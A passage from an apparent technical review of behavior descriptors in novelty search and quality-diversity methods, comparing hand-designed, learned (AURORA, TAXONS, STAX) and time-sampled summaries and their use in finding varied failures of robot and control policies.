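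Gomes and colleagues tested this on the charging task, a chase in which three robots pursue a prey, and a task in which robots must escape through a gate that closes 15 seconds after the first one passes. The derived descriptors had 27 numbers for the chase and 21 for each of the other two tasks, while the hand-designed ones had four for each task. In 20 searches per setting, the hand-designed descriptors led to slightly better controllers in the gate and charging tasks, and both kinds did better than fitness alone. The weights made a significant difference only in the charging task. The searches that used descriptors rewarded fitness as well as novelty, which partly protected them against irrelevant features.

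In the gate task, the derived list also contained the feature most closely related to fitness, which was whether the gate was closing at the end of the run. The experimenters had left this feature out of their hand-designed descriptor.

The weights could be poorly suited to a failure search because they favor features that predict the score. Two failures with different causes can have the same score, and a feature that separates them may then get little more than the minimum weight. The averages and final values also can't show when something happened in the middle of a run, although Gomes and colleagues suggest dividing the run into time segments as an extension. The method still depends on the experimenter's initial list of properties. If that list omits the pole's angle, no later step can add it to the descriptor.

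## The view that the summary should be learned from data

On this view, one should record everything the sensors measure and train a model to find the few numbers that best capture how the runs differ. Even if nobody lists the pole's angle as a feature, the recorded runs contain it, and a program could discover that it varies.

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, argue for learning the summary from data because choosing good features by hand takes knowledge of the robot and the task, which the designer may not have. Hand-chosen features also limit the variety that the search can find.

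A poorly chosen descriptor can make a search much slower. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, compared several descriptors in a simulated maze. MAP-Elites solved the maze within 200,000 tests when the descriptor was the robot's final position. It needed about 900,000 with average laser readings, and bumper contacts were useless. A search that learned its own descriptor succeeded within 500,000 tests, which was worse than the best human choice but better than the other two.

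### How a model learns a summary

Most of these methods use an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns the record of a run into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from the code alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| x_i - D(E(x_i)) \right\|^2$$

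Here *xᵢ* is the record of run *i*, *E* is the encoder and *D* is the decoder. The code is much shorter than the record, so it can't hold everything, and training favors the information that helps most in rebuilding the records. The code then serves as the run's descriptor.

Suppose each cart in a set of runs rolls away from the center at its own steady speed. That speed determines all 500 positions recorded in a run, so an autoencoder with a one-number code could extract it without anyone specifying that speed matters. But the number would be unlabeled, so an engineer would have to watch some runs to learn what it represents.

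An autoencoder needs varied runs to train on, while the search needs descriptors to find varied runs. Grillotti and Cully's method, AURORA, therefore alternates between the two:

1. The program runs some random controllers and stores the full sensor record of each run.
2. It trains the encoder and decoder on the records in the archive.
3. It recomputes the descriptor of every stored run with the new encoder.
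4. It continues the search by altering stored controllers, running the copies and encoding their records. A copy enters the archive if its descriptor is far enough from all the others, and it can also replace a close neighbor that it improves on.
5. After a while, it goes back to step 2. The retraining takes place at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, because the archive changes less as the search goes on.

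"Far enough" has no fixed meaning here, since retraining can stretch or shrink the whole space of codes. AURORA therefore adjusts the minimum distance *d* to keep the archive near a target size *N*:

$$d \leftarrow d\,\bigl(1 + K(|C| - N)\bigr)$$

where |*C*| is the current number of entries and *K* is a small constant. If the archive has too many entries, *d* grows and fewer newcomers get in.

### From the last image to the whole run

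The encoder's input limits what a code can contain. Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space*, used a single camera image from the end of each run. Their method, TAXONS, reduces the image's 12,288 color values to ten numbers, so it is a learned version of the final-state view. They tested it on a maze robot, a four-legged robot and an arm that pushes a cube, with 20 searches per task. TAXONS reached fewer final positions than novelty search that used the true positions, but significantly more than searches with random descriptors.

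In 2021, Grillotti and Cully also used a single final image in two of their three tasks. The learned code still captured more than position. When the code had more than two numbers, their six-legged robot finished at a wider range of tilts than when the descriptor was its final position, and some searches produced behaviors that rolled it onto its back.

In their third task, a robot arm hits a puck around a table, and the encoder read the puck's whole path as 50 positions. To measure the variety of routes, they took all the paths that ended in the same square of a ten-by-ten grid and calculated what share of the grid those paths crossed. Across 20 searches, searching with the learned descriptor produced significantly more varied routes to the same square than searching with the final position. This is direct evidence that a learned summary can preserve differences that final positions leave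 out. However, the search based on final positions found solutions that used less energy.

STAX, a later method by Paolo and colleagues, encodes five images spread over the run and joins the codes. They compared it with novelty search that used true final positions, and measured the share of final positions each method reached.

| Task | STAX | Novelty search with true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing a ball | 90.8% | 91% |
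| Maze | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| Arm with 20 joints | 78.2% | 93.3% |

Using five images instead of one improved final coverage only in the ball task. But coverage depends only on where each run ends, so it doesn't measure whether a summary distinguishes two routes to the same place.

Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, went further and gave the encoder the robot's full state over time. They argue that a final image from a well-chosen camera angle already reflects a good deal of human knowledge about what matters. Their six-legged robot moves for three seconds while the program records 12 joint angles and the body's position and orientation. These make 18 measurements, taken ten times a second, so the encoder reads 540 numbers per run.

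They ran ten searches of 15,000 iterations for each setting. Three of the rival searches used hand-chosen descriptors, each suited to one task. The navigation descriptor was the robot's final position, the fast-walking descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, and the rolling-over descriptor was the body's final direction and sideways tilt. Each descriptor gave the best coverage in its own task, but AURORA did at least as well as the descriptors designed for the other tasks. AURORA also found a way to make the robot fall on its back, which the searches using the navigation and walking descriptors never did.

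Someone testing a walking robot would want to find out that it falls over, and AURORA found this behavior without anyone naming it. But falling over is an easy case for a learned summary, because it changes many of the 18 measurements by a large amount and the robot stays rolled over.

A fourth alternative used the average of each of the 18 measurements over the run. AURORA's coverage was equal or better in all three tasks. Two of the tasks were scored on the final state and the third on time spent with each leg on the ground, so the averages may have done worse because they mix the final state with earlier ones, rather than because they discard the order of events.

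A recurrent encoder reads a run one state at a time and updates a memory as it goes, so it can handle runs of different lengths without padding. LSTM-AURORA, the version of AURORA that *AutoQD* compares against, turns the memory after the last state into the descriptor. It reads only every tenth state, so it can miss brief events. During training, its decoder also receives the true earlier states as it reconstructs each new one. Because neighboring states tend to be alike, the decoder can often do well with little information from the descriptor, so training does less to make the descriptor summarize the run.

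### Learning the grid as well

AURORA's archive has no cells, but *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) learns a grid along with the descriptor. Its autoencoder has a codebook, a fixed number of points in the space of codes, and replaces each code with the nearest point before decoding. Training moves these points toward where codes occur. Each point then serves as one MAP-Elites cell, so the cells gather around behaviors the robot can produce.

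They tested this with a wheeled robot, giving the encoder an image of the robot's final position. Each setting used 2,000 cells and ten searches. In an empty square room, ordinary MAP-Elites with true positions found better solutions overall. In an L-shaped room, the robot could not reach many cells of MAP-Elites' hand-made grid, and the learned grid led to much higher coverage. The comparison supports learned cells when the limits of the behavior space are unknown, but it doesn't test whether they capture timing, since the encoder saw only the end of each run.

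Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis also tried to reproduce AURORA's published maze results and failed, even though they used the original settings and contacted its designers. AURORA did well in their tests only after they limited every number in the learned descriptor to between −1 and 1 and, for the first 1,000 iterations, let new solutions replace stored ones regardless of quality. So learning a descriptor may take considerable work, even though it saves researchers from choosing features.

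### What reconstruction leaves out

The main objection to autoencoders is that the differences a tester cares about most may contribute very little to the reconstruction error. Suppose that in each of 1,000 runs, a cart rolls steadily from the center to a final position between −2 and 2. In ten of those runs, the cart also lurches one unit off its path for five of the 500 steps.

If the code leaves out the steady movement, the average squared error per step is about 0.44. If it leaves out the lurch, the error is 0.01 in each of the ten runs and 0.0001 averaged over all runs. Leaving out the steady movement therefore adds more than 4,000 times as much error on average, so an encoder with room for one number will keep the steady movement and drop the lurch, even if the lurch is the only sign of a fault.

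A different error measure would not remove the problem. In their 2022 paper, Grillotti and Cully justify AURORA with an equation from information theory:

$$H(s) = H(b) + H(s \mid b)$$

*H*(*s*) is the entropy of the runs, a measure of their variety, and *H*(*b*) is the entropy of their descriptors. The last term is the information that the descriptors lose. AURORA's training is meant to reduce this loss, while its search increases the variety of descriptors. But the loss is an average over runs, so omitting a rare event adds little to it. A descriptor that omits whether a lurch happened loses at most 0.08 bits if one run in 100 has a lurch, and up to 1 bit if half of them do. Even a perfect encoder with limited capacity would therefore omit the rare event first.

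The search can make this worse. If the code doesn't register lurches, the archive won't keep runs for containing them, so lurches stay rare in the next round's training data. Once the code does register them, the search will collect different kinds, and later encoders will have more examples to learn from.

Several of these experiments show codes capturing the wrong things, though none planted a short event to see whether it survived encoding. In the 20-joint arm task, STAX learned to describe the whole arm, although coverage depended only on the position of its tip. When Paolo and colleagues showed the encoder only the tip, coverage rose from 78.2% to 86.6%. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) describes a similar problem with a cube filmed from the side, where the encoder also had to represent how the cube's apparent size changed with distance.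 Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis found that too many similar images biased their encoder, so they removed near-duplicates from the training data.

Removing near-duplicates is a sensible way to keep common behaviors from crowding out rare ones. It would help less with the lurch, because a run with a five-step lurch is nearly a duplicate of a run without one.

The reconstruction error may be more useful. In the cart example, a code that omits lurches rebuilds the ordinary runs almost perfectly and the lurching ones slightly worse, so the error distinguishes them. TAXONS uses this error as a second reward, which Paolo and colleagues call surprise. In each round, it randomly favors either novel codes or large errors. According to the 2022 work on sparse rewards, this combination was more robust than either reward alone.

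When Grillotti and Cully rewarded surprise in AURORA with the six-legged robot, coverage fell after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that outliers filled the archive and made the encoder worse. Random noise is also hard to rebuild, so a tester would still have to check whether a large error came from a fault or a noisy sensor.

### Descriptors that change during the search

Because AURORA retrains its encoder, the same run can have the descriptor (0.2, 0.7) before retraining and (−0.5, 0.1) afterward. Recomputing all the descriptors keeps the archive consistent, but it requires storing the full record of every run. It can also bring two runs that were far apart close together, and the program may then delete one.

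When Grillotti and Cully retrained the encoder less than a tenth as often as usual, coverage in the six-legged task dropped significantly. They explain that the archive can change so much between updates that each new encoder rearranges the descriptors.

Even when the encoder is retrained repeatedly, the code can still depend on what the search found earlier. In Grillotti and Cully's maze task, a two-number code placed some robots far apart although they had finished close together. When they trained a fresh encoder on the same final archive, the codes matched the maze much better, so the mismatch had apparently come from the order in which the search discovered the maze. Coiffard and colleagues describe a related bias, in which early, mostly poor runs shape the code and later discoveries are squeezed into a small part of it.

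This makes counts of failures hard to compare. If one search reports 40 distinct failures and another reports 60, the difference may come from their encoders. A tester could pool the runs from both searches at the end, train one encoder on all of them and count again. The experiments above compared methods using fixed, hand-chosen measures, such as the final position or the time each leg spent on the ground. Those comparisons are fair, but even supporters of learned descriptors therefore rely on hand-chosen features to judge whether the learning worked.

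### Telling the encoder which differences matter

One reply to these objections is to keep the learned code but give more weight to some parts of it. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) keep a list of runs that have proved useful for a task. They multiply a new run's distances to all others by its relevance, which is one divided by its average distance to the 15 nearest useful runs. An average of 0.5 doubles the distances, and an average of 2 halves them. Runs close to useful ones therefore get into the archive more easily.

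With the six-legged robot, this produced archives that were better suited to each task but somewhat less varied. In the walking task, the robots used their legs in fewer ways overall, but in more ways among robots that traveled at least 1.4 meters. A tester could put known failures on the list to collect more like them. But the weighting only stretches distances between existing codes. If the encoder has dropped the lurch, a lurching run and a smooth one still have the same code. The weighting can then help only indirectly, by changing which runs the encoder trains on next.

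Coiffard and colleagues change the training itself. They drop the decoder's task and compare runs in threes: a run *a*, a run *p* with a similar score and a run *n* with a less similar one. The encoder's loss is

$$\max\bigl(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m,\ 0\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance between codes. The loss is zero only when *n* is farther from *a* than *p* is, by at least the margin *m*. To counter the influence of early runs, they also delete a random 95% of the archive at regular intervals, always sparing the best solution.

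They ran 20 searches per method. For the three larger tasks, they built on PGA-AURORA, a faster version from *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022). The table gives the median best score, where higher is better.

| Task | Hand-chosen descriptor | Learned by reconstruction | Learned from scores, with deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 3,809 | 2,532 | 5,115 |
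| Running robot | 6,713 | 6,531 | 6,951 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −3.83 | −4.52 | −3.16 |

Training on scores accounted for the gains in walking and running, while the deletions helped mainly in mazes. The full method solved a smaller maze but needed about twice as many tests as plain AURORA.

For a tester, supervision by score could be a step backward, because it pulls together runs with similar scores even if they failed in different ways. The same loss could separate those runs if *p* failed in the same way as *a* and *n* did not, but someone would first have to label the runs by kind of failure.

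Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, took their supervision from other tasks. They trained on one set of random mazes and tested on new ones. Their agent has sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and it can turn left, turn right or step forward. The basic descriptor records how often the agent takes each action for each combination of sensor readings. From searches that succeeded, they collected the descriptors of the first agent tried and of the agent that solved the maze. Each feature *k* then gets the weight

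$$w_k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \left| s_k - \bar{\imath}_k \right|^{\lambda}$$

where *S* is the set of successful descriptors and *ī* is the average initial one. They set λ to 8, so a feature that differs twice as much gets 256 times the weight. Most of the heaviest features turned out to be moves that go against the direct route to the goal, which is what an agent needs to escape a dead end.

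The researchers tested the weights on 5,000 new mazes of each of six types. In every type, search using the learned descriptor solved more mazes than search using final positions, unweighted features or fitness. Its lead was greatest in open mazes surrounded by trees, where agents could explore endlessly without getting closer to the goal. Weights learned in closed mazes worked best there. Agents never met a tree during that training, so the features for trees got no weight and the search ignored them.

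Ignoring trees helps an agent solve a maze, but it would hide any fault that shows up only among trees. Weights that a tester learns from past failures could likewise hide a new kind of failure. The basic descriptor also ignores order, which no weighting can restore.

People can also supervise the encoder directly. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained a descriptor to agree with human feedback and used it in MAP-Elites. This descriptor matched what people wanted much better than descriptors learned from the data alone. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) reports that searches did better when the learned measure predicted human judgments more accurately. A tester could therefore check this accuracy on examples held back from training to decide whether to collect more judgments.

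Asking people whether two runs look different brings back human choice, but it is easier for them than naming the feature that separates the runs. However, they can only judge what they see, and if one run in 100 contains a lurch, someone who watches 50 random runs has about a 60% chance of never seeing one.

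## What temporal detail costs the search

The most direct way to keep events in order is to record the agent's position at many moments and join the records into one long descriptor. The usual worry is that this gives runs too many ways to differ. A robot that pauses at step 40 and one that pauses at step 60 would both count as new, as would one with any other pause, swerve or detour. The search might use all its evaluations on such variations and never reach the behaviors that matter.

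Lehman and Stanley tested in 2011 whether a long descriptor hurts the search and found no sign that it does. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) explained that result differently in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, arguing that a long descriptor hurts the search in some mazes but not in others.

### Four hundred numbers in the hard maze

Lehman and Stanley went back to their hard maze, where novelty search had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs when it compared robots by their end points. This time they recorded each robot's position at up to 200 equally spaced moments, so the longest descriptor had 400 numbers. The distance between two descriptors was the sum of the squared differences, so the final position supplied only one of the 200 terms in the longest descriptor. They ran the search 40 times for each length. It consistently found robots that reached the goal, and even the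 longest descriptor did not significantly increase the number of tests it needed.

This is surprising because the behavior space is so large. Even if each of the 400 numbers could only be "high" or "low", there would be about 10¹²⁰ possible descriptors, yet the search solved the maze after tens of thousands of tests.

Most of those descriptors can never occur, because a robot cannot jump across the maze between two samples. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 100 squares can move one square left or right, or stay put, between samples. With 100 possible values for each of 200 samples, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ descriptors, but at most about 10⁹⁵ of them describe a possible route. That is still far too many to try, so physical limits can't be the whole explanation.

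Lehman and Stanley attribute the rest to NEAT starting with very small networks. A small network can drive straight ahead or follow a wall, but erratic wandering generally takes many connections. The descriptor would also reward erratic routes, but the search finds the orderly ones first.

This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with networks that start out large. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, note that later work got equally good results from novelty search with simpler genetic algorithms. This makes NEAT look less essential, although the finding is about novelty search in general, not 400-number descriptors.

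### Which candidates are worth telling apart

Lehman and Stanley had argued that novelty search is practical because many controllers lead to the same behavior. Kistemaker and Whiteson reply that this helps only if those controllers are *similar*, and they propose a definition of similarity. A candidate's descendant fitness probability is the chance that its descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of generations. For a candidate *x*, a fitness *f* and *K* generations, it is

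$$D_K(x,f) = \sum_{y\,:\,F(y)=f} P_K(x \to y)$$

where *F*(*y*) is the fitness of candidate *y*, and *P* is the probability that *K* rounds of random changes turn *x* into *y*. The definition leaves out the mixing of two parents, because a candidate's prospects would then depend on the rest of the population and change during the search.

They illustrate the idea with a four-by-four grid of candidates. The best candidate is in the top right corner with fitness 6, and fitness falls by one for each step away from it. A random change either leaves a candidate in place or moves it one square up, down, left or right, with equal probability for each option that stays on the grid. The candidates in the top left and bottom right corners both have fitness 3, and a child of either has fitness 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. Because the two corners are mirror images, their descendants have the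 same fitness distribution in every later generation.

The candidate two columns to the left of the best one and one row below it also has fitness 3. But its child has fitness 4 with probability 2/5, because two of its four neighbors are closer to the goal. Two candidates with the same fitness can therefore have different chances of producing a fitter child.

Any two candidates can have the same or different descriptors and the same or different prospects, which gives four possible cases. Kistemaker and Whiteson call conflation "aliasing."

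| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **Different descriptors** | Overdiscrimination: the search does the same work twice | Discrimination: the search can follow up both |
| **Same descriptor** | Weak aliasing: the search saves work | Strong aliasing: the search may drop the more promising one |

They predict that merging candidates with the same prospects will save tests, and that merging candidates with different prospects can save tests only if the prospects are close and the descriptors were far apart before the merge. If the descriptors were already close, the search gave little reward for finding the second candidate, so merging saves hardly any work.

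### Merging the right squares and the wrong ones

The experiment tested the predictions on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a problem simple enough for the prospects to be calculated. Each candidate consists of four points that all start in one corner, and each random change moves every point by up to three squares in each direction. The goal is to get the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three points have no effect on fitness. Each search ran 70 times, and a run stopped if it had not succeeded after two million tests.

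| What the descriptor contains | Result over 70 runs |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 runs failed |
| Three points | 21 runs failed |
| Only the point that matters | 63,440 tests on average |
| The same point, with mirror-image squares merged | 27,427 tests on average |
| The same point, with the wrong squares merged | 64 runs failed |

The first two rows show the damage people fear from long descriptors. The irrelevant points move independently of the first point, so the search can always find a new arrangement of them without getting closer to the goal.

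The last two descriptors have the same number of possible values, and both come from folding the grid in half. One folds it along the line from the start to the goal, which puts equally promising squares on top of each other. The other folds it along the opposite diagonal, which puts the goal on top of the start. Once the search has covered the half of the grid where it began, nothing in the other half counts as new, even though the goal is there.

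Kistemaker and Whiteson also merged neighboring squares into larger blocks. This never helped, and it did harm once the blocks were bigger than a typical random change. With changes of up to three squares, the harm increased sharply when the blocks grew from two squares wide to five. With changes of up to six, it increased sharply between widths of five and ten, and with up to 12, between ten and 20. The search can't distinguish candidates within a block, so it wanders at random until it crosses the edge. This would also explain why only the coarsest grids slowed Lehman and Stanley's maze search.

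### One sample or eight

They then returned to mazes and compared two descriptors. The first was the robot's position at the end of its 400 steps. The second was its position every 50 steps, which gives eight points, or 16 numbers. They ran both in the medium and hard mazes and in a new "star" maze with many narrow corridors, again 70 times each, with a limit of 200,000 tests per run.

Nobody can calculate a network's prospects in a maze, so they used two substitutes. They assumed that robots with similar end points have similar prospects, because fitness depends only on the end point. To judge how much the earlier positions add, they measured the correlation between the eighth point and each of the first seven. If the correlation is high, robots that finish close together were mostly close together earlier too, so the eight-point descriptor separates few robots that the end point alone would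 not.

| Maze | Correlation with the end point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | high | no significant difference |
| Medium | lower | one point needs fewer tests |
| Star | 0.55, slightly above the medium maze | one point needs many more tests |

The hard maze suggests another explanation for Lehman and Stanley's result. Their 400 numbers may have done no harm because the earlier positions largely repeated what the end point already showed. Their own explanation may still hold, since small networks may be one reason the positions are so closely related. But in the medium maze, the longer descriptor did slow the search with the same kind of growing networks, so starting with simple networks is not enough to prevent a slowdown.

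The star maze contradicts the prediction. Its correlation is almost as low as the medium maze's, so the shorter descriptor should have performed better there too, but it performed much worse. Kistemaker and Whiteson tried several other mazes, and the star maze was the only exception. They looked at the robots' routes and found that many robots got stuck in the narrow corridors, so quite different controllers had nearly the same end point. They suggest that, in this maze, a robot's whole route may affect what its descendants can do. They also acknowledge that their prediction may be incomplete.

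The first suggestion seems more likely, because a correlation can't show whether information is useful. A low correlation means that the earlier positions contain information the end point lacks. In the medium maze, this information was apparently a distraction, while in the star maze it seems to have separated promising robots from stuck ones. If so, a low correlation predicts that the choice of descriptor will matter, but not which descriptor will work best.

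But this explanation lets the theory accommodate either result, since nobody can check the prospects in a real maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson acknowledge that this limits the theory's practical use, because anyone who could calculate every candidate's prospects would already know every candidate's fitness and have nothing left to search for. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

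Experiments with robot swarms support the point about correlation. In Gomes and colleagues' 2013 work, long lists of samples did not hurt the search in the gathering task, but two extra features hurt it in the charging task. A robot with a top speed of 12 centimeters per second can move at most 60 centimeters in the five seconds between samples, in an arena three meters wide, so each sample limits the next. Gomes and colleagues mapped the behaviors the search had found, and these behaviors differed much less than random lists of 50 numbers would. The two extra features in the charging task had no such correlation with the others.

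So how much a descriptor slows the search depends less on its number of entries than on how many of them can change independently and whether those changes help the search progress.

### When every direction is new and the robot is still trapped

A short descriptor that records order can also lead a search astray. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, showed that the success of quality-diversity searches depends on how well the descriptor is aligned with quality. A year later, *Quality Diversity* took the question to harder mazes and compared two descriptors:

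- The endpoint descriptor is the robot's final position, which is two numbers. It is closely aligned with quality, since a robot that keeps finishing in new places will eventually finish at the goal.
- The direction descriptor divides the run into fifths and records whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. Its five entries allow 4⁵, or 1,024, patterns. It is poorly aligned, because robots can produce every pattern without reaching the goal.

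The aim was to collect the best robot for each of the 1,024 direction patterns. Whichever descriptor guided the search, the final score added up how close those robots came to the goal, measured along a drivable route. The direction descriptor rewards the same variety that the score counts, so one would expect searches that use it to score highest.

The researchers compared 15 methods. One rewarded only closeness to the goal, ten came from pairing five search algorithms (including novelty search and MAP-Elites) with each of the two descriptors, and four used both descriptors together. Each method ran 20 times on each of three mazes, for 900 runs in total. The small maze has one trap around the start and allows plenty of time. The two "gauntlets" each have four routes to the goal, several larger traps and a strict time limit. Some routes are easier than others in the asymmetric gauntlet, while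 those in the symmetric one are about equally hard.

In the small maze, searches guided by direction generally did better than those guided by end points, if they also rewarded quality. In the asymmetric gauntlet, the two did about equally well. In the symmetric gauntlet, the hardest of the three, searches guided by end points did better, building significantly better collections of direction patterns than searches guided by direction.

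The reversal makes sense because a robot can earn a reward for each new pattern of turns inside a dead end, such as north, then east, then south, without learning anything about getting out. In both gauntlets, every search guided only by direction was worse at finding solutions than the method that simply rewarded closeness to the goal. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of these five searches found any solutions, two in 20 runs.

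Even the small maze had a few cases of this. In most runs, MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although they had filled every cell in the archive. Much of the archive in those runs consisted of hundreds of versions of the same failure, in which the robot drove around inside the first trap and never left.

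The experiment doesn't isolate how much temporal detail hinders the search, because the two descriptors differ both in what they measure and in whether they record order. A path of positions would probably have been much better aligned than a series of compass directions. But the direction descriptor has only 1,024 patterns, so it is very unlikely to have failed because its space was too large.

### Searching with two descriptors at once

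The best methods overall used both descriptors without joining them into one. The most successful one gives each robot three scores: the novelty of its end point, the novelty of its direction pattern, and the share of robots with similar direction patterns that it outperforms. One robot ranks above another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A robot that finishes somewhere new can therefore survive even if its direction pattern is common.

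This combination was among the best methods in all three mazes. It had a clear lead in the asymmetric gauntlet and tied with the best method guided by end points alone in the symmetric one. Searches guided by direction alone improved quickly but stalled at a low score, while those guided by end points alone reached a high score slowly. The combination reached a high score quickly. But when the researchers counted only progress toward the goal, the best searches guided by end points alone got significantly further in the symmetric gauntlet than those that used both descriptors.

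Joining the descriptors into one list of seven numbers would be simpler, but the article warns against this for MAP-Elites because the cell counts multiply. If end points had 1,000 cells, a joint grid would have 1,024 × 1,000 cells, or just over a million, compared with 2,024 for two separate grids. Novelty search has no cells, so a joint list is feasible there, but the researchers did not test one.

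### Long descriptors in an archive with cells

Fixing the number of cells avoids this growth but makes each cell very wide. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*. 10,000 cells allow 100 intervals for each number in a two-number descriptor, but only about 2.5 for each number in a ten-number descriptor.

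They studied CMA-MAE, an algorithm that keeps moving its candidates toward whatever improves the archive most. It subtracts a discount from the score of each new candidate. Each cell has its own discount, which rises as the search finds good candidates there. Two new candidates in the same cell get the same discount, even if one is close to an unexplored cell. If they also perform equally well, the algorithm has no basis for choosing a direction. Kistemaker and Whiteson had the same problem with large blocks of squares.

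Tjanaka and colleagues replaced the cells' discounts with a neural network that gives a slightly different discount for each descriptor. The archive still stores candidates in cells, but the cells no longer guide the search. The table shows coverage on an artificial problem that squeezes most candidates into the middle of the behavior space.

| Numbers in the descriptor | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | With the neural network |
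|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 9% | 96% |
| 50 | 41% | 24% | 87% |

Coverage drops sharply when the descriptor grows from two numbers to ten, but it doesn't keep falling as descriptors get longer. MAP-Elites covered far more cells with 50 numbers than with ten. In another task, the descriptor was an image of 784 pixels and the cells were 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Every method tested filled at least 98% of that archive. The paper attributes this to the digits being so alike that small changes to a picture could move it from one cell to the next.

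Others have tried to do without cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, argue that dividing the space into cells stops working when descriptors are long. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, add that a grid also works poorly when the set of reachable behaviors has gaps, an odd shape or no outer limit. The set of possible recorded paths often has gaps and an odd shape, because walls and speed limits rule out most combinations of positions. When a search with many time samples does poorly, the grid may therefore be at fault rather than the samples.

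### When the aim is a collection of failures

The experiments by Lehman and Stanley and by Kistemaker and Whiteson measure how soon a search finds one solution, but two descriptors can do equally well on that measure and still lead to different solutions. In the gathering task, Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference in best fitness between recording the swarm's spread over time and recording its number of clusters. But with the first descriptor, the search found strategies in which robots used the walls to find each other, and with the second it found robots that followed one another in a line. Someone collecting strategies would therefore have needed both descriptors, even though either was enough to find a single good controller.

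The rule for harmless merging also has to change, because a tester can safely merge two scenarios only if they lead to the same *kinds* of failure, and equal chances of a low score don't guarantee that. In the artificial grid, merging mirror-image squares more than halved the number of tests, because either square leads to the goal equally well. Merging carts that leave the track on the left with carts that leave on the right may also reach a first failure sooner, but the archive will then keep only one of the two failures. They may have different causes, since a trained network needn't handle left and right in the same way.

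In one respect, long descriptors are less of a problem for a tester than for Lehman and Stanley. Their search could keep enlarging the robot's network, whereas a tester keeps the policy fixed and changes only the scenario. In Cart Pole without randomness, the four starting values determine the entire run, so runs can differ in at most four independent ways, however long the descriptor is. This limit helps less if the policy reacts sharply to tiny differences, because similar scenarios can then lead to very different runs. It also helps less if the scenario is a landscape with hundreds of adjustable heights, or if chance events during the run add variation.

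Measuring correlations in a batch of recorded runs is a quick first check on whether extra samples would add anything, but it can mislead a tester. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 runs, a cart rolls steadily to a final position between −2 and 2, so it is halfway there at the midpoint. In the other ten, it swings out to 1.5 at the midpoint and returns to 0 by the end. The correlation between the middle and final positions is about 0.97, so the middle position looks redundant. But only the middle position distinguishes the ten swinging carts from carts that never left the center.

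Using two descriptors together looks like the most useful of these methods for testers. A descriptor of timing alone has the same weakness as the compass directions, since a cart can wobble safely in hundreds of rhythms and fill an archive without failing once. A second descriptor, such as the largest distance from the center, can draw the search toward the edge of the track. With 1,000 cells for timing and 50 for distance, two separate grids need 1,050 cells, while a joint grid needs 50,000. The separate grids don't guarantee a failure of every rhythm at every distance, so a tester who wants those combinations needs the joint grid.

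*Quality Diversity* suggests testing the second descriptor by running novelty search with it alone and seeing whether that beats a search for high scores. A tester could do the same with failures. If novelty search on the largest distance finds fewer failures than a search for low rewards, the descriptor isn't leading the search toward failures, and the tester should try another one before adding detail about timing.

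## Which summaries separate late recoveries from slow drift

How much timing detail a descriptor needs depends on which runs it must distinguish. Late recoveries and slow drift are hard to tell apart. In a late recovery, the agent leaves the acceptable range and returns only near the end of the run. In a slow drift, it moves away from correct behavior so gradually that no single step looks abnormal. The two probably have different causes, as with the carts at the start that lunged off the track and those that crept off it. Yet they can have the same average, and either can look like something less worrying.

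### Four runs with the same average

In a constructed example, a program records a vehicle's distance from the center of its lane for ten steps, and the vehicle should stay within a distance of 1.

- Run A has an early excursion. The distance is 2 at steps 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise.
- Run B is a late recovery. The distance is 2 at steps 8 and 9 and 0 otherwise.
- Run C is a slow drift. The distance rises evenly from 0 to 0.8.
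- Run D has a steady offset. The distance is always 0.4.

| Summary | A: early excursion | B: late recovery | C: slow drift | D: steady offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Samples at steps 5 and 10 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Visit counts | 8 steps at 0, 2 at 2 | 8 steps at 0, 2 at 2 | 1 step at each of ten distances | 10 steps at 0.4 |
| Share of time over the limit | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
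| First crossing | step 2 | step 8 | none | none |
| Time to recover | 2 steps | 2 steps | none | none |
| Fitted trend per step | −0.145 | 0.145 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Half-run averages | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.18, 0.62) | (0.4, 0.4) |

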